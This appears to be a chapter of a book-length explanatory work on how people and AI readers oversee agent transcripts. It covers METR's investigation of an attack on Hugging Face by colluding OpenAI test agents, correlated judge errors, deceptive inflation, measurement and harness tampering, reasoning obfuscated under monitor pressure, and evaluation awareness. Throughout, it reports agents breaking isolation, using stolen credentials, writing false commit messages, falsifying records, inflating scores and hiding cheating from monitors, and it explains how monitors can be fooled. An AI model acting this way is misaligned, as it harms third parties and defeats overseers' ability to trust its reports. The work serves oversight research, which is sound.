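After the attack on Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research had no activations to examine and far more text than they could read. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they gave most of the reading to an AI model and what went wrong.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had tasks that were impossible as set, and they were trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95 per cent of the agents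 ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

### Thirty years of reading

Two people from METR and one from Redwood worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. They had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought.

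Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even if every transcript had been only a million tokens long, one person would have needed more than 30 working years to read them all.

OpenAI chose the transcripts, and its first selection left out most of the agents' activity. It had assembled about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. To see how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board. Fifteen were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to agents in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30 per cent of the agents' activity.

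For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had found by searching for the message board's name. Some were already in the first set. The investigators drew another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a likely author. They could check the transcripts because they also had a copy of the message board, just as the auditor in an earlier example could compare an agent's log with a mail gateway.

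They had taken the word PHASEONE, which appeared in many messages, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. From the larger set, they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had sent hundreds of assignments to others.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them. They looked for places where an agent had seen the time, for example by asking the computer for the date, and assumed that the steps in between took equally long. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 120, they dated step 110 to 14:05. To test the method, they hid a known time and estimated it from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is weak evidence of how accurate the estimates are in long stretches without one. The general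 course of events is probably right, but the method can't always show which of two agents did something first.

### A reader that took the agent's side

The investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. In a typical search, Sol went through every transcript in pieces, looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. It listed the most relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another Sol agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, and wrote a report. By the time a person saw an anecdote, Sol had usually selected it, described it and judged how much it mattered. The investigators ran twelve such searches over the full set. Sol's reports came to well over a thousand pages, and they didn't have time to read them all.

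METR found that Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository. It gave the change the commit message "isolated diagnostics", which was false and made it look harmless. The Sol agent that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that the agent's behavior was malicious and deceptive.

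The investigators asked another Sol agent to review the episode. It replied that the first Sol agent might have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from the other agents on the message board. It added that, as far as the agent knew, the repository's owner might have approved too. METR saw no evidence that either Sol agent had lied or deliberately played down the episode.

The other agents had no authority to approve a change to Hugging Face's code, but within the transcript their approval counted as permission. A transcript may make this kind of mistake more likely because it includes the agent's reasons at length and nothing from the people the agent harmed. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme version, in which models asked to grade a transcript sometimes started doing the agent's task instead.

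METR gives three reasons for caution about its own findings:

- **Sol made mistakes, and the investigators probably didn't catch them all.** It left a large amount of data out of an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained some tool calls that were not what had really run, which an early search for deception had missed.
- **Sol's biases may have coloured the investigators' impressions.** The anecdotes it chose may make the agents look more honest than they were, or more impressive and better organised.
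- **Sol may have deceived the investigators.** Some of the attacking agents ran on the same model, and reading about agents that colluded might have made it more inclined to do so. The investigators noticed no lies but aren't confident that they would have.

These problems affect some of METR's findings much more than others. The investigators sorted messages into types, such as questions and files, mainly with fixed text patterns. Sol helped to write the patterns, but anyone with the data could rerun them and get the same counts. But the finding that agents very rarely thought about hiding from people depends on Sol recognising and reporting such thoughts. Sol's tendency to interpret the agents charitably would make these thoughts seem rarer than they were. The figures on motives are also uncertain. Sol labelled 97 of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour as wanting information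 about the scoring program or access to it, but the investigators had no time to check these labels carefully.

Readers of the published report are even further from the original text. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI let them publish only 30, so they paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases.

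METR believes that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors. It also says the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI help, and the length of the transcripts supports this. In practice, METR could either use an unreliable AI reader or leave most of the record unread.

### Measuring leniency

In their study of coding agents' reports, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how often a model reader judges claims too generously. When simple rules couldn't match a claim in a report to an entry in the log, they asked a language model, which they call the adjudicator, whether the log supported the claim. A human coder then judged 99 of these claims without seeing the adjudicator's verdicts.

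| | Adjudicator: supported | Adjudicator: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: supported | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| Human: unsupported | 37 | 26 | 63 |
| Total | 66 | 33 | 99 |

The adjudicator found 67 per cent of the claims supported and the human 36 per cent. They agreed on 55 of the 99, or 56 per cent. But two readers who gave their verdicts at random would also agree on some claims, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

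κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If both readers had kept their overall rates but assigned verdicts at random, both would have said "supported" for 0.667 × 0.364 = 24.2 per cent of claims and "unsupported" for 0.333 × 0.636 = 21.2 per cent. Chance agreement is therefore 45.5 per cent. Observed agreement was 55.6 per cent, so κ = (0.556 − 0.455) ÷ (1 − 0.455) = 0.185. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

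In this sample, the adjudicator accepted 66 claims, and the human rejected 37 of them (56%) as unsupported by the log.

That standard is open to question. In an earlier round the coder could also answer "partial", and did so for 77 per cent of the claims. A strict person and a lenient model forced to choose between yes and no would disagree in just this lopsided way, even if they understood the log equally well. The sample also contained only the claims that were too difficult for the matching rules. So the result shows that an overseer who wants a strict reading can't assume a model will provide one, but it doesn't show that models misread logs in general.

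Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also warn of self-preference, a model's tendency to favour text from models like itself. They used a model from the same family as most of the agents for other steps in the study. They had planned to repeat the work with an unrelated model but didn't.

### More models, same mistakes

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves, which is good reason to worry about self-preference. One likely cause is that similar models make similar mistakes, so a judge is unlikely to flag a mistake it would have made itself.

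Shared mistakes are common even among models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a four-option question, two models picking at random among the three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time.

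The overlap was larger between models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture, so Sol was a particularly poor choice for finding Sol's mistakes. The overlap was also larger between more accurate models. An overseer who switches to a better reader should therefore expect fewer errors, but the agent might also make a larger share of those that remain. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and any capable model may tend to choose them. This would help explain the overlap, but it would still be a problem for an overseer.

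It also limits what an overseer gains by asking several models and taking a vote. If every pair of n judges has the same correlation r between their errors, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

effective judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are worth 9 ÷ 4.52, or about two. A thousand judges would be worth only 2.3.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the best single judge did better than the panel, because the weaker judges tended to be wrong on the same items and could outvote it. The paper contrasts this with a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues, in which a panel of small, varied models beat a single large judge on six datasets. So panels can work, but the number of judges is a poor guide to how well they work.

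Even different kinds of judge can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster judges. The language models repeated nearly all the errors that one decision model had made with confidence. A second decision model, from another company and built on a different base, shared errors with the other judges on six of seven sets of ratings.

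The data couldn't show why. The judges may have learned the same habits in training, or all read the grading instructions too literally. The human raters may also have followed unwritten conventions, in which case the fault lay in the instructions and another model wouldn't have helped.

### What people miss

People have different weaknesses from models, and their main problem with transcripts is length. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three user studies in which people checked AI agents' work. People missed errors when they used the usual display, which lists and summarises the agents' steps, and long lists overwhelmed them. Summarising several steps at once shortened the record but could hide mistakes in how the agents carried them out.

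The researchers then tried a display that let people navigate the details from a higher-level description of the work. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, it improved people's confidence more than their accuracy. That could leave an overseer worse off, since someone who feels sure of a verdict is less likely to recheck it.

Developers at work seem to read even less. Shipi Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who, according to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full reviews. In another study, four software engineers paid less attention as the task went on and overlooked details of what the assistant had produced. Both studies are too small to show how common this is, but the length of the logs is probably one reason it happens. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh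 describe a team of five agents that had to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, which produced a log of 7,230 words.

Passi and Singh also spent time in a biology laboratory that tests how well AI agents do routine research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average those figures across the group. Its answer was close enough to the right one to pass. When the researchers went through the agent's work, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group.

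The agent got the right number by luck. If three flies move at 6, 10 and 14 millimetres per second, measuring only the second gives the correct average, but measuring only the first or third would be badly wrong. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Checking the answer couldn't have exposed the faulty method, and neither could a quick look at the log by someone who didn't know why biologists average each fly separately.

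Knowing the subject also helped the researcher decide where to look. In another task, an agent had to classify whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The researcher first looked at a graph of the left and right legs, because a walking fly moves them alternately. If the two lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The researcher can check this without relying on the agent's explanation.

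However, this check can miss labels that are off by one frame. One programming language the laboratory uses numbers the first item in a list as 0, and another numbers it as 1. If an agent doesn't adjust for this when moving data between them, every label shifts to the neighbouring frame of the video. The program still runs without errors and the legs still alternate on the graph, so someone has to compare a few labels with the video itself to catch the mistake.

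Passi and Singh argue that reliable agents can be harder to supervise than unreliable ones, because people become complacent when the work is usually right. They also object to making users responsible for an agent's mistakes without giving users the time, training or authority to catch them.

### Reading intentions into a transcript

A careful reader may still see more in a transcript than it contains. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language with research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. They urge researchers who study scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

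The warning applies to the Hugging Face transcripts, in which agents wrote about altruism and sacrifice and greeted the message board with "OH MY GOD!" A phrase that would reveal a person's feelings may reveal much less about a model, because models learn to write from human text. METR's evidence that agents helped each other is stronger where it rests on what they did. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments that could benefit only other agents.

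Even a single word can be hard to interpret. One agent considered writing some code differently because it would look "less suspicious". METR lists this among the possible signs that agents wanted to avoid detection by people. A Sol agent disagreed, because the surrounding text was about software that rejects malicious-looking content. Sol has tended to read the agents charitably, which is a reason to distrust its interpretation, but it may well be right here. Reading the full passage would settle it.

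Model readers also report intentions that aren't in the text. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to list the steps that agents said they were going to take, and checked 171 of them by hand. The agents hadn't stated 33 of these. In some cases the agent had described how a fix worked, and the model had listed the description as a planned step. The researchers judged this accurate enough for their purposes, but a similar error rate would be serious when judging whether an agent had planned to deceive someone.

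Summerfield and colleagues worry about readers who attribute too much to a model, while METR worries about a reader that excused too much. An overseer can avoid some errors of both kinds by first recording what doesn't depend on motive, such as that the commit message was false. It can then consider separately whether the agent meant to deceive a person or get past an automated check, though the answer may remain uncertain.

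### Checking the reader

The guide by Dubois and colleagues recommends that people read some transcripts themselves before they ask a model to read the rest. In the guide's main example, agents did unexpectedly badly on a set of cybersecurity tasks. The researchers read some of the failures and found that agents had refused to take steps they considered too dangerous. A search for words such as "sorry" found few of these refusals, because models refuse in many ways. The researchers then wrote instructions for a model to find the refusals, and its labels matched a researcher's in 99 per cent of 400 samples.

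That is far better than the 56 per cent agreement in the study of agents' reports, probably because the question was easier. A refusal is usually obvious from the text, but deciding whether a log supports a claim takes judgement. A good score on one question therefore doesn't guarantee a good score on another. The guide also advises repeating the check whenever the model changes.

The people who check a model's labels should judge the transcripts before seeing those labels, and without knowing what result the researcher hopes for. Robert Wood wanted this precaution for the N-ray photographs. The checkers should also read some of the transcripts in which the model found nothing, since checking only the ones it flagged can't reveal what it missed.

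However, a modest sample can't rule out infrequent deception. Suppose a model finds no deception in 1,200 transcripts, and a person reads 100 of them at random and finds none either. If 3 per cent of the transcripts contained deception, the chance of missing it in all 100 would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5 per cent. So the set could still contain 30 deceptive transcripts. Where transcripts are as long as METR's, a person could instead check random passages with the surrounding text, but deception spread over many steps might not be visible in any one passage.

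Dubois and colleagues also recommend making the model cite the passages it relies on, because models sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. This helps prevent invented evidence but does much less to prevent overly charitable interpretations of real evidence. Sol could have quoted the commit message correctly and still failed to describe it as deceptive.

An overseer could test whether a reader is charitable to the agent by showing it two versions of a transcript that record the same actions, one with the agent's justification and one without. A reader that condemns the actions only when the justification is missing is relying on the agent's account of itself. Some justifications are good, so the test should use cases where people have already agreed that the agent did wrong.

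The guide suggests using several different models and reviewing the cases where they disagree. A second copy of the same model isn't enough, as METR saw when the second Sol agent was even more forgiving than the first. A model from another developer should share fewer of Sol's errors, though studies of correlated errors suggest it would still share many. Models that share an error won't disagree about it, so people should also check some cases where all the models agree. The evidence for much of this advice is thin. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that much of what people know about reading logs comes from informal experiments and anecdotes.

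Models may be more useful for showing people where to look than for making the final judgment. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) includes a test of this ability, using real coding sessions in which a user later objected to one of the agent's decisions. The model sees the session only up to the objection and has to identify the decision that the user should have checked, such as deleting saved data while tidying up. The standard is based on users' objections, so it doesn't depend on another model's opinion of the agent. But it covers only the decisions that users noticed, and a model could do well on it and still miss those that nobody caught.

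## What if the observed system can affect the instrument?

Like physicists, overseers of AI agents have to watch for errors in their own assumptions and instruments. Kepler and Tycho brought different assumptions to the sunrise, but the sun rose the same way whatever they believed. An AI agent, by contrast, can affect the evidence about itself. It may be able to edit the files its overseers will read, and it may behave differently when it recognises a test. Its developer may also have trained it on the verdicts of the monitor that now checks its work. Researchers who study people have long dealt with such problems.

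### Subjects who react

An interviewee may tell a researcher what she thinks the researcher wants to hear. Marchionni, Zahle and Godman (2024), in *Reactivity in the human sciences*, use the word reactivity for such cases, in which studying people changes them in ways that affect what researchers can claim to know. Reactivity can occur while researchers collect data or later, when people act on the results. For example, a correct forecast of an epidemic can make people so careful that they contain it.

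Ian Hacking, who also wrote about the two microscopes, studied how people respond to being classified. His *Kinds of People* (2006) uses the example of multiple personality. A few psychiatrists began to diagnose it around 1970, when patients had two or three personalities each. Within a decade the average was 17. Patients developed the symptoms their therapists expected, and as those symptoms became more extreme, therapists came to expect more extreme ones. Hacking calls this a looping effect and describes the people in such studies as "moving targets".

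Looping may not require awareness. Marchionni and colleagues mention the philosopher Harriet Fagerberg's example of the virus that causes Covid-19. Knowledge of the virus led to restrictions, the restrictions changed which variants spread best, and the virus adapted. Training also works by selection, so a model can adapt to a monitor without representing that the monitor exists.

Reactivity doesn't always spoil a result. If every model is ten percentage points more careful when watched, an overseer can still test which of two models is more careful. But the comparison is misleading if one model recognises the test more often than the other.

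### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that protects a diamond in a vault full of machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera would show after a possible plan is carried out. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system carries out a plan that leads to one of those. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might involve tampering with the camera so that it shows the diamond even though the diamond is gone.

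The predictor has to account for the tampering to predict that video correctly, so its internal calculations should reflect a fact that the video hides. The proposal is to add a reporter, a component that uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers would train it on simple cases where people can check the answers.

The intended result is a direct translator, which puts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. But the result might instead be a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would say.

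| Case | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the diamond is safe | Diamond | Safe | Safe |
| Training: a thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | Gone | Gone |
| Later: a thief takes it and tampers with the camera | Diamond | Gone | Safe |

The two reporters give the same answers in training, so both get full marks, and more cases of the same kind wouldn't separate them. Truth probes trained only on truthful contexts failed for much the same reason. Mistakes by the people who supply the answers favour the wrong reporter, the human simulator. If they get one case in 100 wrong, the human simulator matches all 100 of their answers and the direct translator matches only 99.

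The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives an honourable mention to a proposed remedy that would reward reporters for being sensitive to what is really happening. It uses pairs of worlds that look identical on camera, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator gives the same answers in both. However, a reporter could respond to the difference without describing it truthfully.

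Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find one plausible way it could fail. Their argument shows only that good answers to easy questions can't rule out that training has produced a human simulator. It doesn't show that training usually would.

### A log with the errors left out

The vault is hypothetical, but developers already train models on the judgments of people who see only part of what happened. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare examples of a model's behaviour, a program infers from their choices how much they value each one, and training makes the model do more of what they seem to value. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when those people see only a log.

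In one example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then a program called CUDA. After installing the driver, it can stop, install CUDA normally, or install CUDA with an added instruction that discards error messages, so that a failure doesn't appear in the log. Installing the driver earns 1 point, and a working copy of CUDA earns another 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5 points, or 6 if the agent hides the failure.

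Suppose the installation of CUDA works half the time. If the log mentions only the driver, the person reading it thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there (worth 1) and that it hid a failure (worth 1 − 6 = −5). A silent log therefore looks worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, and the two ways of installing CUDA compare as follows:

| | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Log any errors | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
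| Hide any errors | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |

Training on this person's feedback teaches the agent to hide errors, although the person would rather see them. The person isn't especially gullible. With these values, hiding errors earns the agent better feedback unless the person suspects that more than five in six logs that show no errors conceal a failure.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. For each course of events, they define two errors:

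overestimation = max(0, apparent value − true value)

underestimation = max(0, true value − apparent value)

They then average each error over everything a policy, or way of acting, might lead to. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if its average overestimation and its apparent value are both higher than the reference policy's. In the example, hiding errors raises the average overestimation from 0 to 0.5 × (−2 − (−5)) = 1.5, and the apparent value from 3.5 to 4.5.

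The other fault is overjustification, in which a policy has a lower average underestimation than the reference policy but also a lower true value. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10 per cent of the time, and the person suspects a hidden failure behind 90 per cent of silent logs. The agent should stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1. But the person would value the resulting log at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4, while they would correctly value an attempt to install CUDA with errors logged at −2.5. Training therefore teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding a failure. So an overseer can't solve the problem just by being more suspicious.

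Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always produce the same log, and feedback leads training to a policy worse than the best one, that policy must show at least one of the two faults. As defined, neither fault requires intent. The theory assumes that what people see depends only on what happened, so it doesn't cover agents that describe their own results. The web shop's agent described its own results, which gave it another way to appear more successful than it was.

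A possible remedy is to work out what the person believed had happened and treat their feedback as a judgment of that. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared on video to be holding it, and people rated it highly. If the training program had taken their beliefs into account, it could have inferred that people like grasping and rewarded that.

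Even a perfect model of the person's beliefs may not be enough. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so we can't tell from the person's choices whether they value success equally with error messages on or off. In a simulation by Lang and colleagues, the agent still learned to hide errors. Lang and Forré work out when such ambiguity disappears. They also suggest using existing AI models to help estimate what people believe, but their work is theoretical and they haven't tested this.

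### From faked diamonds to edited scores

An agent that hides an error alters what a single log shows. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) considered systems that interfere with several measurements at once to fake success. They built four datasets and tried to separate real successes from fake ones without being told which were which. In one dataset, short programs guard or steal a simulated diamond, and three checks measure the shine of the vault's contents, their hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes a diamond. A thief might leave a rock as hard as a diamond while other code falsifies the shine and description checks.

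Several detection methods beat simple baselines on these programs, but none did on a more realistic set, in which faulty code could pass all its tests. Roger and colleagues made the fakes themselves, partly with a language model's help, instead of training a system to tamper, and they didn't optimise the fakes to evade detection.

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examined published records of five real agent systems for tampering. In four of them, agents repeatedly change their own harness, test the new version and keep the changes that seem to work. In the fifth, they change only their task files and settings. One example of tampering is a two-line edit, among many harmless ones, that replaces the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 before saving it. These agents are supposed to edit their harness, but other agents have falsified records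 without permission, as some of the Hugging Face attackers did with their transcripts.

The auditor, GPT-5.6 Luna, reported tampering in 18.3 per cent of the rounds of changes in one system and 84.6 per cent in another. The rates for the other three systems fell in between. In an earlier test with planted edits, Luna had found 74.9 per cent of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless edits. These false flags could inflate the results, because one round can contain many edits. If a clean round contained ten edits, each with an independent 6.3 per cent chance of a false flag, Luna would report tampering in about 48 per cent of such rounds. The definition of tampering also doesn't require intent, so some findings may be careless programming.

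More worryingly, in the two systems with the longest runs, some edits that Luna flagged in the first ten rounds were still in the final agent after 80 to 100 rounds. A system that keeps whatever scores well will tend to keep edits that inflate the score.

### Text written for its grader

Training can change what overseers read without anyone editing a file. Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for succeeding at a task. Honest work succeeds 30 per cent of the time, while cheating always earns the reward. The developer has a monitor read the model's reasoning during training and cancel the reward whenever it finds a plan to cheat.

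| What the model does | Average reward before | Average reward after |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without writing down the plan | 1 | 1 |

At first the model has no incentive to leave its plan to cheat out of its reasoning. Once the developer penalises stated plans, cheating without stating the plan earns the most reward, and training makes this more common if the model ever tries it. The monitor then finds fewer plans to cheat, which the developer could easily mistake for less cheating. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that when they penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model could learn to hide the intention and keep cheating.

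The main argument for leaving at least one channel untrained is that it preserves evidence that training hasn't shaped to satisfy a monitor. A developer who never grades the model's reasoning keeps this evidence but loses a way to correct the model. The rule is hard to follow, because a developer who discards every version of a model that triggers the monitor and releases the first one that doesn't is also selecting for models that hide their plans, even if nobody grades the reasoning.

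*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) argues against leaving the reasoning alone, because ordinary training already shapes it. A model that learns to reason briefly, for instance, may drop information that a monitor needs. The paper proposes training models to write reasoning that reduces uncertainty about their output:

information = uncertainty given the prompt − uncertainty given the prompt and the reasoning

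Suppose the prompt alone suggests a 50 per cent chance that the web shop's agent will run the real test suite, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the agent's reasoning raises that estimate to 90 per cent, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, so the reasoning has supplied 0.53 bits of information. This measure doesn't reveal to the model which kinds of behaviour a monitor is looking for. The method substantially restored monitorability in models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, in some cases through direct pressure from a monitor.

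These results are a good reason to keep testing the method, but reasoning can predict an output without revealing whether that output is true. For example, the reasoning "I will tell the user that all tests pass" helps an overseer predict the closing message but doesn't show whether the tests passed. A developer who trains the reasoning also needs evidence from an untrained channel, such as a record of which tests ran, to check whether the training worked.

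### Watched and unwatched

A model can also react to observation by recognising a test, as Claude seemed to do on a coding benchmark without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews the evidence that this matters. Frontier models score well above chance when asked whether a transcript comes from an evaluation or from real use. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or removing reasoning about being in a test changed the rate of covert actions. But Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that such changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. The effect therefore seems to depend on the model and the kind of behaviour, so an overseer can't assume it is present or absent.

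Suppose, for illustration, that an agent skips its tests in 2 per cent of the sessions it believes are evaluations and in 20 per cent of the others. If it recognises 90 per cent of evaluations, it will skip its tests in 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 per cent of them. If it almost never mistakes real work for an evaluation, the rate in real use will be close to 20 per cent. Running more evaluations of the same kind wouldn't correct the underestimate, because they would all have the same bias.

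Telling a model that it is being watched is a poor way to measure how observation affects it. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) studied models whose conduct depends on oversight, and found that reinforcement learning can strengthen this dependence. Every trained version was also more likely to think it was being tested when told that a monitor was watching. A model that behaves better after this message may therefore be responding to the monitor or to a suspicion that it is being tested. Its reasoning may not show which, because the trained model generally didn't mention such suspicions.

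Models can also learn about evaluations from their training data. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* also summarises work by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), who found that this knowledge may make models behave more safely even if they never mention being tested. This resembles Hacking's loop, because researchers describe how they test models, later models learn from the descriptions, and the old test no longer measures quite what it did.

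Social scientists sometimes deal with this by hiding an experiment's purpose from participants, then checking whether they guessed it. An overseer can similarly check samples of real work without notice. The overseer then doesn't have to build a convincing imitation of real use, but will discover some misconduct only after it has done harm.

### The cost of fooling several channels

A system that can influence one instrument may not be able to influence the others. The web shop's agent can easily write anything in its closing message. But to support a false claim about an email, it would also have to change the log, the mail service's record and the customer's inbox so that they all match.

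Roger and colleagues point out that failed attempts at tampering may leave evidence. In the simulated vault, a thief who fakes the hardness and the shine but forgets the printed description makes the three checks disagree. Even an agent that could fool each of three channels four times in five would fool all three only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). In almost all other attempts the channels would disagree, which is a warning that a single measurement can't provide.

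The calculation assumes that the agent has to fool each channel separately. If all three channels copy the same file, the agent can fool them all by falsifying that file. Training can create a similar weakness. If a developer rewards a model whenever three monitors all approve, training favours behaviour that satisfies all three, whether or not the work is good.

Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent sensors but not to rely on them, because the sensors may fail against a sufficiently capable system and nobody can tell in advance when that will happen. They also consider it dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it. Avoiding that need seems right as a long-term aim, but it is no reason to do without the sensors in the meantime.

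An overseer can also make influence harder without adding any channels, by choosing the check after the agent has finished. If the shop's owner picks a basket at random then, the agent can't have prepared a correct price for that basket alone, so the easiest way to pass may be to fix the discount.
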